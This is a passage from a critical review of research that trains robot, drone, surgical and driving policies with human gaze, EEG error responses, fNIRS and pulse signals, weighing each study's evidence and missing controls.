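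An annotator's mark is easier to interpret than gaze because the annotator has decided that one object matters to the driving decision, while a driver's eyes may land on a cyclist, a shop sign and the speedometer within two seconds. However, the annotator decides without time pressure, so the mark may not reflect what a driver would prioritize in moving traffic. It is also unclear how much the annotator's choice added. Training another version on the software's unreviewed suggestions would test that.

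### Finding a truck in a forest

GRIL trains one network to predict both the demonstrator's action and gaze. In *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Bera, Goecks and colleagues, 2021), a person flew a simulated four-rotor drone through a forest to find a yellow truck. The network received images, depth measurements and motion data, but no GPS position. It produced four joystick values and the two coordinates of the predicted gaze point.

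The joystick and gaze predictions depend on the same internal features, so learning to predict gaze also changes the features that control the drone. The training loss is the squared error in the joystick values plus the squared error in the gaze point, weighted equally. For comparison, Bera and colleagues trained the same network with the gaze weight set to zero, so both policies were the same size.

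The demonstrator made 200 flights, each with a different combination of starting point and truck location. The researchers trained policies on 180 of these flights and tested them on the other 20 combinations. Over six training runs, gaze raised the average success rate from 16.8% to 30.5% (reported p = 0.031). If the test was two-sided, as is usual, that is the lowest p-value possible with six pairs of runs, which means the policy trained with gaze did better in every pair.

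The collision rate hardly changed, at 52.5% without gaze and 50.8% with it. The demonstrator often looked to one side just before the drone turned that way, which could have helped the policy learn to search. The demonstrator's gaze also moved between nearby obstacles, and the network learned to predict these movements too, but it did not get noticeably better at avoiding trees.

Bera and colleagues also conclude that gaze made flights more direct, because a score combining success with path length rose from 0.08 to 0.14. In its usual form, this score counts every failed flight as zero, so it rises when more flights succeed, even if they are no more direct. Dividing each score by the success rate gives about 0.48 without gaze and 0.46 with it, so the successful flights were probably no more direct with gaze.

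The demonstrator practised until they felt confident, and the paper reports no test of their piloting skill. The experiment is good evidence that gaze can help a policy learn to search, but it doesn't show that an expert pilot's gaze would help more.

### Racing with pilots' gaze

Pfeiffer, Wengeler and colleagues (2022), in *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing agents*, used recordings of eighteen drone-racing pilots flying a figure-eight track in a simulator, at about 12 seconds a lap. The researchers kept only laps without a crash and trained a network on about 509,000 frames to predict where the pilots looked. Its predictions fell mostly on the next gate, as the pilots' gaze had.

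They then passed this network's internal features to a second network that controlled the drone. The controller also received the drone's speed and orientation, and those of a human lap it had to follow. It did not receive the drone's position on the track, so it had to infer this from the camera.

The pilots supplied the flight paths and gaze data, and a conventional control program with exact knowledge of the drone's state calculated the right command at each moment. It did this even after the learning controller had drifted off course, so training used DAgger rather than plain behaviour cloning.

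The researchers compared three sources of visual information. The controllers were otherwise the same, and each flew 18 laps ten times.

| Visual information | Completed flights, laps used in training | Completed flights, new laps |
|---|---|---|
| Features from the gaze network | 159 of 180 (88%) | 130 of 180 (72%) |
| Whole camera image | 110 of 180 (61%) | 70 of 180 (39%) |
| Points tracked from frame to frame | 99 of 180 (55%) | 104 of 180 (58%) |

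The gaze network's features clearly worked best, although the controller using tracked points did no worse on new laps than on familiar ones. On the new laps, it also predicted the control program's commands more accurately than the controller using gaze features, but it completed fewer flights. Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to how well a controller flew, as it had been to how well one played Space Invaders.

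Whether the pilots' gaze caused the improvement is less clear. The gaze network was trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs and then on the half a million frames of the race track, so its features might have been useful without any gaze data. To check this, the researchers could have trained the same network on the same frames to locate the next gate, whose position the simulator provides. If the resulting controller flew as well, the pilots' eye movements would have added nothing beyond the rule "look at the next gate".

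The controller followed laps that people had already flown, at roughly their pace, though Pfeiffer and colleagues describe the result as human-level flight. They tested the controller only in simulation but think it could run on a real drone.

### Using the pilot's gaze during the flight

Air-Guardian, from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses the pilot's gaze to help decide whether the pilot or the system steers. It compares where the pilot is looking with the parts of the scene its network attends to, and can step in when the pilot's attention wavers. A Forbes article quoted in MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* (2026) reports that it reduced flight risk and improved navigation in tests. The quoted passage gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of the size of the benefit.

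Air-Guardian needs a person and an eye tracker whenever it runs, unlike the robot policies that Pani and colleagues trained. The eye tracker lets it detect that a particular pilot has not looked at the aircraft ahead, which a gaze predictor working from the camera image could not do.

Live tracking doesn't transfer the pilot's skill to the network, which flies no better on its own afterward. A disagreement between the pilot and the network also doesn't show which is wrong. The pilot may have noticed something the network did not detect, or may be following an instrument through covert attention, without looking directly at it. Air-Guardian is therefore evidence that gaze can help people and machines share control, but not that gaze is a better training signal than actions.

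### Surgeons who steer by looking

Many medical systems that track gaze use it as a live control. *Gaze-Guided Robotic Vascular Ultrasound Leveraging Human Intention Estimation* (Bi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that let clinicians use their gaze to move or focus a surgical camera, guide a needle or get an instrument from a robotic scrub nurse. Other researchers use gaze to rate surgeons' skill. None of these uses requires the machine to learn to perform surgery.

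Bi and colleagues built a robot that moves an ultrasound probe along a blood vessel. When the vessel divides, the operator looks at the branch the robot should follow. Operators also often glance at nearby anatomy, so a network uses about the last two seconds of gaze, together with the vessels the robot has been following, to estimate whether the operator wants to switch. The researchers tested the complete system on a model arm.

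This network learned from recorded gaze to interpret the operator's wishes, not to do the operator's job. The network that finds the vessel in the image learned mainly from artificial attention maps. A program made these maps by scattering points around vessels that people had already labelled. Bi and colleagues preferred them because real gaze was noisy and hard to collect.

Research on sonographers has come closer to teaching a skill. Bi and colleagues cite a system that used gaze to better predict how the probe should move to reach standard views in pregnancy scans. A robot could in principle follow such predictions.

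### One surgeon's camera movements

The da Vinci surgical robot has separate arms for its instruments and camera, and surgeons must stop using the instruments while they move the camera. *Gaze-based Learning from Demonstration In Surgical Robotics* (Chen, Ingleton and colleagues, 2023) describes a student project at the University of British Columbia. The students trained a model on a surgeon's gaze and tried to predict where the surgeon would put the camera. They used the robot manufacturer's recordings of one expert surgeon performing one task.

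The students' first model received only the instruments' positions, and its errors had a standard deviation of 4.3 millimetres. This fell to 2.0 millimetres when they added the instruments' angles and the surgeon's gaze. They added both at once, so the improvement may have come entirely from the angles.

The test may also have been too easy. In earlier tests, the students split individual moments at random between training and testing. If they did so again, many test moments came a fraction of a second before or after a training moment, when the camera was in nearly the same place. They also could not try this model on their laboratory's robot, because the recordings came from a newer version of the robot.

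The project matters because it combined a real expert, a real surgical system and a model of the expert's actions. However, the model would still need a surgeon's gaze as input whenever it runs, and it controls only the camera. Surgical policies that learn how to handle tissue from recordings of a surgeon's gaze seem rare.

### Following a thread without gaze data

Surgical policies trained on actions alone have made considerable progress. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught an inexpensive robot arm to help a surgeon sew. The arm does a job that an assistant normally does, grasping the loose thread between stitches and pulling it out of the way. One operator demonstrated this 160 times by remote control on a silicone skin pad in less than an hour.

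The researchers trained four kinds of policy and gave each 20 attempts to grasp the thread. SmolVLA and π0 are pretrained vision-language-action models, while ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. Depth errors are attempts in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it.

| Policy | Success | Depth errors | Sideways errors | Success with a changed background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
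| ACT | 50% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 35% | 0% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| π0 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 50% |

Each policy had only 20 attempts, so the ranking is uncertain. Even the gap between the best policy, with 15 successes, and the worst, with 10, could be due to chance.

π0 then worked with a surgeon who was sewing on the silicone pad, and followed the thread correctly for 23 of 25 stitches. The surgeon could make small adjustments, such as moving the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper. The live trial was therefore easier in one respect than the laboratory test, but a human assistant would get the same help.

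More demonstrations reduced incoherent attempts but did not eliminate the depth errors. Removing the side camera made depth errors much more common, at 40% to 65% of attempts. The robot seems to lack visual information about distance, which more recordings from the same cameras would not provide.

### Whether gaze could correct errors of depth

Gaze data would probably do little to fix this failure. An ordinary gaze recording marks a point on a flat image, so it could show which pale line is the thread, but not whether the thread is 20 or 21 centimetres away. The policies could usually find the thread already.

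The directions of a person's two eyes can in principle be used to calculate how far away they are looking, because the eyes turn inwards to look at something close. If their pupils are 6.3 centimetres apart, the lines of sight to a thread 50 centimetres away meet at an angle of about 7.21°. If the thread is one centimetre closer, the angle is about 7.36°. The robot needs to be accurate to less than a centimetre, but typical eye-tracking glasses have an error of 1–2°, which is far larger than this 0.15° difference.

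The da Vinci console offers a better opportunity to estimate depth from gaze, since it shows each eye a different image. Chen, Ingleton and colleagues used a tracker that recorded a separate gaze point for each eye, and the offset between the points depends on depth. However, the two camera images already contain the same offset, so gaze would only help a program decide where to measure it.

In *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recover three-dimensional shape from the images of a two-lens surgical camera. They trained it on 30,000 pairs of synthetic surgical images they had created, for which they knew the exact distance to every surface, and on real surgical images that software had labelled with estimated distances. They then trained a policy on 180 to 200 demonstrations of each task, using the network's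 features as the policy's visual input.

On a real surgical robot, the policy tied a knot in 7 of 10 trials. ACT, trained on the same camera images without the depth features, never succeeded, and Diffusion Policy succeeded once. Without the special training on surgical images, the policy failed every attempt at the knot. A second task used a gallbladder in animal or human tissue outside the body. The robot had to grasp the gallbladder, pull it aside and make a cutting motion at its border with the liver, though it did not cut the tissue. The policy succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while ACT and Diffusion Policy never succeeded.

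Using gaze to fix depth errors would have to compete with this method, which needs no eye tracker. Gaze looks more promising for two other problems. When Wang, Yang and colleagues removed the blue surgical drape around the silicone pad, ACT made depth errors in 70% of attempts, up from 25%. They suspect that ACT had been judging distance partly from the background. That would be causal confusion, which a penalty like GABRIL's might discourage. However, the pretrained policies already handled the change better than ACT without using gaze.

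The other problem arose in the gallbladder task, mostly after the robot had grasped the organ, when the policy sometimes failed to find the edge between the gallbladder and the liver. Sheng and colleagues note that even people find this edge hard to see. An experienced surgeon's gaze might mark it more reliably than a beginner's, so it would be useful to train the same policy on each kind of gaze for this task and compare the results.

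## Brain responses to errors as a reward

Gaze can guide a policy towards the right part of a scene, but it doesn't show whether the policy's last move was good. Error-related potentials come closer to showing this. These signals appear in a person's EEG when the person makes a mistake or watches a machine make one, so an observer can react to a robot's errors without pressing a button or speaking.

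### Recognising the response

*Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) describes the brain's usual response to an error. The voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips about 200 milliseconds after the error, rises at about 300 and dips again at about 400. This pattern is clear in an average over many errors, but other electrical activity mostly hides it in a single trial, so a decoder has to learn it from labelled examples.

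Vukelić and colleagues collected examples by asking 16 people to watch a simulated robot arm carry a block past a wall to a target. Each person saw 500 movements, of which 100 went in the wrong direction. The researchers took the EEG from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the start of each movement and labelled it according to whether the movement was an error or correct. They then trained a separate decoder for each person. EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, performed best.

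Nine participants wore a cap with conductive gel and seven wore a dry cap, which is quicker to put on. In pairs of one error and one correct movement that it hadn't trained on, EEGNet identified the error about 91% of the time with the gel cap and 84% with the dry one, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure is called the AUC. EEGNet did just as well with only 16 of the gel cap's 64 electrodes.

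Before each movement, a green arrow showed the correct direction, which a route-planning program had calculated. Participants only had to notice whether the arm followed the arrow. The experiment therefore shows that EEG can reveal when someone notices an error, but not that the person could have judged the movement without the arrow.

### Learning from unreliable verdicts

The simplest way to use the decoder is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever it reports an error. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use a more gradual version:

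reward = task reward + α · (0.5 − p)

Here p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person noticed an error, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. With α = 0.3, the reward for an action falls by 0.12 if p is 0.9 and rises by 0.12 if p is 0.1. If the decoder is completely unsure (p = 0.5), the reward doesn't change.

Even a fairly accurate decoder raises many false alarms when errors are rare. If 10% of a robot's actions are errors and the decoder correctly classifies 80% of errors and 80% of correct actions, only about 31% of the actions it flags (0.08/0.26) are real errors.

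A wrong action still receives a penalty four times as often as a right one, so the robot can tell them apart by trying each several times. If it tries one wrong action and one right action once each, there is a 64% chance that the wrong one receives more penalties and a 32% chance of a tie. After five tries of each, the chance that the wrong one has more penalties rises to 97%. With a decoder that is right only 60% of the time, the robot needs about 45 tries of each to reach 97%.

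Penalizing a controller when an observer's brain responds to an error only works if the penalty is assigned to the action that caused the response. When an observer notices an error late, the penalty may be assigned to the next action, which could be the correction. Zhuang and colleagues mention this delay as one reason why their driving system instead uses the road scene to predict a different brain response.

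More trials also don't help with errors that the decoder consistently misses. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), the decoder recognised 77% of errors in which a game-playing agent moved to the wrong square, but 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed where it was. A policy trained on this signal would receive slightly less pressure to avoid the second kind of error. If observers didn't react to some type of error at all, the policy would receive no pressure to avoid it.

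The number of trials is also a serious limit. An observer can provide perhaps a thousand reactions in a long session, while the simulated arms in two of the experiments below trained for 150,000 and 250,000 steps. Researchers therefore have to get more training signal from each reaction, either by training a model to predict the person's judgments or by reusing old recordings.

### From single choices to whole tasks

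*Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* (Iturrate and colleagues, 2010) presents an early version of the idea. People watched a robot perform a task, and a decoder distinguished several levels of error from their EEG in single trials. The robot could then learn similar new tasks from the decoded rewards. Iturrate and colleagues hoped the rewards would also capture individual preferences that would be hard for a programmer to specify.

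In 2017, a group in Bremen used error potentials as the only reward for a robot arm that was learning to respond to hand gestures. The arm moved left, right or forward after each gesture, and the learning algorithm treated the absence of an error potential as approval. The decoder's accuracy, averaged over errors and correct movements, was 91% for seven people using a simulated arm and 90% for seven using a real one. The simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

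People using the real arm chose their own gestures, so the verdict depended on what they wanted the arm to do. The experiment is therefore a good example of a brain signal that conveys a person's own judgement. But the task was easy to learn. The algorithm chose between three movements and received a verdict on each, so it was always clear which choice the verdict concerned. The group had also trained the algorithm beforehand on another person's gestures, with simulated feedback that contained no errors.

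In longer tasks, a controller needs a way to learn from a small number of human judgments. Vukelić and colleagues describe a method that Akinola and colleagues published in 2020. One network was trained on live brain responses to predict which moves a person would approve of. A separate policy then learned from an ordinary reward for reaching the goal, and followed the network's suggestions early in training. This made early learning faster in a simple navigation task, and performance stayed stable after the human feedback ended.

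Xu and colleagues collected all the brain responses before training began. Five people watched an agent play simple games on a grid, with one move every 1.5 seconds. For a maze game, the researchers showed each person 20 sample runs, containing about 506 moves on average, and fitted a reward function to the decoded responses. An agent that also received this reward learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as one rewarded only for winning.

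The weight on the learned reward fell during training, from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. By then the agent was learning almost entirely from whether it won, which limited the effect of errors in the learned reward.

The researchers also tried a simpler method that uses a verdict at every step of training. It needed about 2,070 verdicts for the maze, which would take 52 minutes at that speed. Each person's session for a game lasted less than 15 minutes, so the observers can't have watched all of this training live.

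Training a decoder requires examples of errors, and collecting them usually requires someone who already knows the right moves. Xu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training a decoder on a game about catching a falling egg, where the best move is obvious, and then using it on the maze. Its AUC there was 0.81, compared with 0.89 for a decoder trained on the maze. Error responses therefore seem similar enough across simple games for a decoder to transfer between them.

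### Compared with pressing a key

Observers could also report errors by pressing a key, which needs no electrodes or decoder. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to watch the maze game and press one key for a right move and another for a wrong one. With 1.5 seconds between moves, the workers who responded to at least half of them labelled 53% of wrong moves and 74% of right moves correctly. In EEG recordings from 12 people, the decoder classified 73% of wrong moves and 70% of right ones correctly.

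The brain signal was clearly better at identifying wrong moves in this comparison, but the workers were anonymous and unsupervised, while the people wearing electrodes were in a laboratory. The workers also had to press a key after every move. Pressing it only when they saw an error would have been easier and might have given better results.

Vukelić and colleagues made a closer comparison of EEG and keyboard feedback, although with only six people. Three gave feedback through a dry EEG cap and three through a keyboard. Each person gave 1,000 live verdicts on a simulated arm. As in Akinola and colleagues' method, a network learned from the verdicts, then suggested moves early in the training of the final policy. The researchers also trained versions after randomly reversing 30% of the key presses.

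The table shows the final scores, from 0 to 1. A higher score means the arm reached its target more often or by a shorter route.

| Feedback | Score for each person |
|---|---|
| Brain responses | 0.59, 0.33, 0.60 |
| Key presses | 0.65, 0.62, 0.63 |
| Key presses, 30% reversed | 0.69, 0.48, 0.67 |
| None | 0.23 |

All the policies with human feedback had a higher average score than the policy without it, though the lowest brain-based score was within the no-feedback policy's margin of error. Key presses did slightly better than brain responses and gave more consistent results. Reversing 30% of the key presses did little harm for two of the three people, which fits the argument that errors average out.

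The brain-based results are harder to explain. The best score, 0.60, came from the feedback of a person whose decoder had an AUC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing. The decoder for the worst score had an AUC of 0.65. The researchers measured these AUCs on just 60 movements per person, so the weakest decoder may have been better than it looked. The suggested moves may also have helped for some reason unrelated to the person's verdicts, for example by making the arm explore more consistently. Training another policy on random verdicts would have tested this.

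### Replayed brain signals

More recent experiments have used harder robot tasks, but no one watched the robot perform them. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) trained a simulated arm to move a can across a table without hitting objects such as a cereal box and a bottle. The brain signals came from an older dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot do unexpected things.

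For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on the other 11 people's data. The decoders' accuracy was usually between 70% and 90%. The researchers then replayed the person's EEG during the arm's training and added 1 − p to the reward, where p is the decoder's estimated probability of an error, so actions rated less likely to be errors earned more. For comparison, they trained one policy with only a reward for success and a penalty for collisions, and another that also had a hand-written reward for staying close to an ideal path.

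| Reward | Success early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| With replayed brain signals | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| With the hand-written path reward | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The brain signals appear to have made an almost impossible learning problem manageable. But the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for the late brain-based policies, and the hand-written reward worked better on average.

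Kim and colleagues present the method as a way to teach a robot unspoken preferences, such as keeping a comfortable distance from obstacles. This experiment can't show that the method does this, because the 12 people never saw the simulated arm or the cereal box, so their EEG couldn't reflect how close they wanted the arm to get to it.

It is also unclear what the replayed signals contributed, because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched the recordings to the arm's actions. A recorded error response can guide the arm only if it coincides with one of the arm's errors. A program could arrange this by deciding whether each action was wrong and choosing a matching recording, but then the judgement would come from the program, and the EEG would only add realistic noise to the feedback.

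Kim and colleagues used the same dataset in their experiment with a seven-joint arm that had to carry an object past obstacles. They replayed the recordings in sequence and varied the weight α in the formula given earlier.

| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success | Average number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
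| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

They conclude that a moderate weight speeds up learning and that a high one makes the arm too cautious. This pattern is plausible, but the standard deviations for success ranged from 32 to 45 percentage points, much larger than the differences between weights. For collisions, the standard deviations were several times the averages. In the experiment with the can, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results, so the best weight may depend heavily on the task and the exact formula.

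If the sequence of recordings was unrelated to what the arm was doing, the added reward was effectively random. Neither experiment included a control with shuffled recordings. Until someone runs that control, these results are weak evidence that human judgement improved the policies, and better evidence that this kind of training can tolerate a noisy reward.

### Blood flow instead of voltage

The fNIRS research by Santaniello and colleagues uses changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, the decoder distinguished good from bad performance with an average F1 score of 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. An F1 score is high only if the decoder finds most examples of a category and raises few false alarms. For three levels of performance, the score was 46%, compared with 33% for guessing. An earlier version, *Mapping Neural Signals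 to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), reported scores of up to 86% after the researchers selected the most useful features.

The decoder didn't work on new people. Its two-way scores fell to 44–54%, and rose only to 52–57% after the researchers adjusted it with some of each person's data.

Part of this drop may come from how the researchers divided the recordings. Each example covered about five to seven seconds and started one or two seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring examples shared most of their data. If the researchers assigned examples to training and testing at random, many test examples would have been nearly identical to training examples, which would have made the original scores too high.

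In 2026 the group used these recordings to train a policy. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, had a simulated robot learn to pick up and place a cube, partly from moves recorded while 21 people watched or controlled it. The decoded signal could affect training in three places:

- the reward for a recorded move
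- the Q-value, which is the learner's estimate of the total future reward after that move
- the move's priority, which determines how often the learner trains on it

A control policy received the same recorded moves without the brain signal. Using the brain signal to change the Q-values clearly improved learning, and using it to change the priorities helped a little. Using it to change the reward made little or no difference, even though error potentials are most often used as a reward. Santaniello and colleagues think the Q-values worked best because they influence the policy most directly. The signal helped most at the start of training and stopped helping once the robot succeeded more than about 20% of the time.

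The researchers also reversed some of the decoder's outputs at random. The advantage from changing the Q-values shrank as they reversed more outputs, which is good evidence that the decoder's output contributed to that advantage. This test is more informative than any in the two experiments with replayed EEG.

However, reversing half of a two-way decoder's outputs should remove all the information from it. With half reversed, the policies trained on observers' data still did about as well as those using the three-way decoder, which still beat the control in most comparisons. Some of the improvement therefore probably came simply from changing the values, regardless of the brain signal.

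Santaniello and colleagues labelled each move for the decoder by comparing it with the choices of near-optimal policies, not by asking participants to judge it. They acknowledge that the labels may not match the participants' judgement. They could also have used these policies to label the moves directly, without the decoder.

### Whose verdict the policy receives

Only some of these experiments used live brain signals, and in most of them a program had already determined which actions were wrong.

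| Experiment | When researchers recorded the brain signals | What determined the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture-controlled arm in Bremen | Live | The participant's own choice for the real arm; instructions on a screen for the simulated one |
| Xu and colleagues, learned reward | Before training, on the same maze | The observer's judgement, read by a decoder trained on an easier game |
| Vukelić and colleagues | Live, but only in the first stage of learning | A route-planning program |
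| Kim and colleagues, moving a can | Years earlier, with a different robot | Labels in the older dataset |
| Kim and colleagues, seven-joint arm | Years earlier, with a different robot | Labels in the older dataset |
| Santaniello and colleagues | Before training, on the same simulated task | Near-optimal policies |

None of these experiments tested whether an expert's error response is more useful than anyone else's. Their tasks were simple enough for an ordinary observer to recognise a mistake, often with the help of an arrow or instruction. Such tasks are reasonable for developing a decoder, but they leave out the cases where expertise would matter most. For example, an experienced surgeon might react when an instrument pulls slightly too hard on tissue, while a beginner would notice nothing until the tissue tore.

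Decoding may also be harder in a real operating room or cockpit. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked people to watch a maze task with combinations of visual, sound and touch feedback. Conflicting feedback makes error responses harder to decode, though their training method improved accuracy over the standard EEGNet. A pilot may well face this kind of conflict when an alarm sounds but the instruments look normal.

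Even a perfectly decoded error response doesn't show what the machine should have done. The arm in Vukelić and colleagues' study could move in six directions. If one is correct and all are equally likely, finding it takes 2.58 bits of information. Learning that a particular direction is wrong leaves five possibilities and provides only 0.26 bits, while a demonstration of the correct move provides the full 2.58. Ruling out one option is even less useful for a steering wheel, which can turn to any angle.

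*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around this limitation. Ten people looked at AI-generated images and rated each as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A decoder predicted the ratings from EEG with about 81% accuracy. When it detects dissatisfaction, a language model rewrites the prompt and the system generates another image. The language model has to infer what to change, because the decoder only predicts whether the person is satisfied.

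This decoder learned from people's own opinions, so its labels are closer to human judgement than those from a route-planning program. But the participants expressed the same opinions by pressing a button. Zhang and colleagues intend the system for people who can't easily speak or move. A brain signal could be far more useful to them than to a surgeon or racing driver who can take the controls and demonstrate the right action.

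## Surprise and bodily arousal as warnings of danger

A driver's heart, skin and blood vessels can react to danger while a collision is still avoidable, whereas an error-related potential appears only after something has gone wrong. Several research groups have recorded these bodily reactions from people driving or riding in simulated cars, and used them to guide a policy away from danger while it learns.

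### Pulse as a reward

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used the body's "fight or flight" response, in which fear moves blood away from the skin and weakens the pulse at the fingertip. Four licensed drivers, each with at least seven years' experience, wore an optical sensor on one finger while driving a simulated car round a maze for about 20 minutes. In one example, the driver's pulse began to weaken before the car hit a wall.

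The researchers trained a network to predict the strength of the pulse, from 0 to 1, from the driver's view. They then combined its output with an ordinary reward:

reward = λ · task reward + (1 − λ) · predicted pulse strength

The controller earned less reward in scenes like those that had alarmed the driver, because the predicted pulse was weak. The task reward was for driving fast, getting far from the start or reaching a goal, depending on the experiment. A collision subtracted 10 points and ended the attempt.

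On average over ten training runs, the car learned faster and drove longer without crashing when trained with the combined reward than with the task reward alone. A λ of about 0.25 worked well. With λ at zero, the car stayed safe by barely moving. McDuff and Kapoor also tried weighting the pulse term by 1/N in the Nth attempt, so that it soon faded. This car learned even sooner to avoid crashes.

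The network may not have learned much about anyone's pulse. For the driver whose network the researchers used in these experiments, the typical error was 0.189. They compared this with random guessing, which had an error of 0.339. But if the guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would have had an error of about 0.18, slightly lower than the network's. The scenes the network rated most alarming showed nearby walls and tight turns, so it may mainly have learned to recognise those.

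McDuff and Kapoor tested a version of this explanation by replacing the predicted pulse with 1 − exp(−distance to the wall). The pulse-based reward worked better. But if the distance was in metres, their substitute is already 0.95 at three metres from the wall and hardly changes beyond that, so it gives almost no warning until the car is very close. A formula that reacted earlier or took speed into account would have been a harder test.

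### Adding pulse and smiles to a cloned policy

The same laboratory later compared the pulse signal with behaviour cloning in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, 2019). The researchers trained a policy on 50,000 images to imitate one person's steering. At each moment, the policy scored five steering angles. The researchers added a bonus to each score based on the view in that direction, and the car took the angle with the highest total. The bonus changed the car's choices without any retraining of the policy.

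One version used the predicted pulse. Another used a smile-predicting network that the researchers had trained on webcam recordings of five drivers exploring the maze. Each policy drove for 2,000 seconds in total, restarting from a random place after every collision.

| Policy | Collisions | Average time before a collision | Area covered per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 230 | 7.6 s | 14.2 m² |
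| Cloning alone | 38 | 52.9 s | 13.8 m² |
| Cloning with predicted pulse | 23 | 87.6 s | 10.9 m² |
| Cloning with predicted smiles | 27 | 79.8 s | 13.3 m² |

The pulse bonus reduced collisions by 39%, from 38 to 23, though chance could just about explain a drop of that size. It also made the car explore more slowly.

The smile result makes the pulse result harder to interpret. A weak pulse is supposed to indicate fear and a smile pleasure, yet training a controller to avoid weak pulses had nearly the same effect on collisions as training one to seek smiles. Perhaps both networks gave higher scores to open road than to walls. Training a controller with a bonus for open space, which the simulator could calculate without human data, would have tested this.

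### Passengers' discomfort

The reactions of passengers in a self-driving car could also serve as training data. *Towards personalized human AI interaction* (2017) describes a reinforcement-learning system that used EEG, pupil size and eye position to detect what interested a person, and suggests using a passenger's comfort as a reward in future work.

Discomfort is fairly easy to provoke in a simulator. In *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018) wanted to detect discomfort from wristband, pupil and body-movement data so that a car could adapt its driving. They had 40 people ride at 100 km/h towards a truck travelling at 80 km/h. The car started braking only nine metres from the truck, when a collision was about 1.6 seconds away.

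In *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used passengers' brain signals in the training itself. Ten people with no driving experience watched a simulated car deal with a braking vehicle, a vehicle cutting in and a crossing pedestrian. They first pressed a key whenever they felt at risk, and the researchers used these key presses as labels to train a decoder for each person. The decoders' average accuracy across risky and safe moments was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

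The car then learned by reinforcement learning while the same people watched. Whenever the decoder detected risk, a standard formula for following another vehicle at a safe distance took control of the car, and the policy also trained to imitate the formula's choices. In separate test drives without this help, the policy improved faster than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and it accelerated and braked more smoothly. The safety results were less consistent, and in the braking and pedestrian scenes it kept a significantly larger safety margin only in the first ten test drives.

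The formula supplied the right action, and the passenger's brain activity only determined when to use it. A program could have triggered the formula whenever the gap became too short, or the passengers could have kept pressing the key. Zhang and colleagues did not test the gap rule, or a formula that took over at random moments, so the benefit may have come from the formula alone.

The fNIRS signal is also too slow to prevent an accident here. The blood-flow response takes five seconds to peak, and in that time the car would travel about 69 metres at 50 km/h. The vehicle ahead was only 20 to 40 metres away when it braked. Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem and use the signal to speed up learning instead.

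Some recent research on comfort avoids brain and heart signals. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* uses posture instead, and notes that earlier measures such as EEG, heart rate and blood pressure were difficult to collect.

### Nissan's Brain-to-Vehicle project

Nissan (2018) announced Brain-to-Vehicle, a system that would read a driver's EEG. When the EEG indicated that the driver was about to steer or brake, the car would start the movement 0.2 to 0.5 seconds before the driver did. When driving itself, the car would detect the driver's discomfort from the EEG and change its driving style.

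Braking that much earlier at 50 km/h would shorten the stopping distance by about three to seven metres. The Swiss university EPFL began working on the project with Nissan in 2011 and delivered the brain interface in 2014. EPFL's *A smart car that can read brain signals* describes how the car would combine EEG with its own sensors to warn the driver if it approached a red light and the driver's brain showed no sign of intending to brake.

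Early braking helps a driver carry out a decision they have already made, but it doesn't teach a car to make that decision. The discomfort function is closer to a reward, because it would let a passenger's reactions shape how the car drives.

Nation Thailand's *Using AI to maximise driving pleasure* (2018) reported that Nissan expected to commercialise its Brain-to-Vehicle technology in about five to ten years. No product seems to have followed yet. Lucian Gheorghe, who led the project, moved on to a programme that trains people. Nissan (2023) reported that brain training had improved the cognitive functions of its Formula E drivers.

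Gheorghe also took part in a study described in the University of Essex's *How the brain revs up to make racing drivers go faster* (2025). Over ten sessions, novices and Formula E drivers wore EEG caps while driving a simulated street circuit. The researchers now hope to use brain signals to train drivers instead of cars, by giving racing drivers feedback as they practise.

### Brain responses to a braking car

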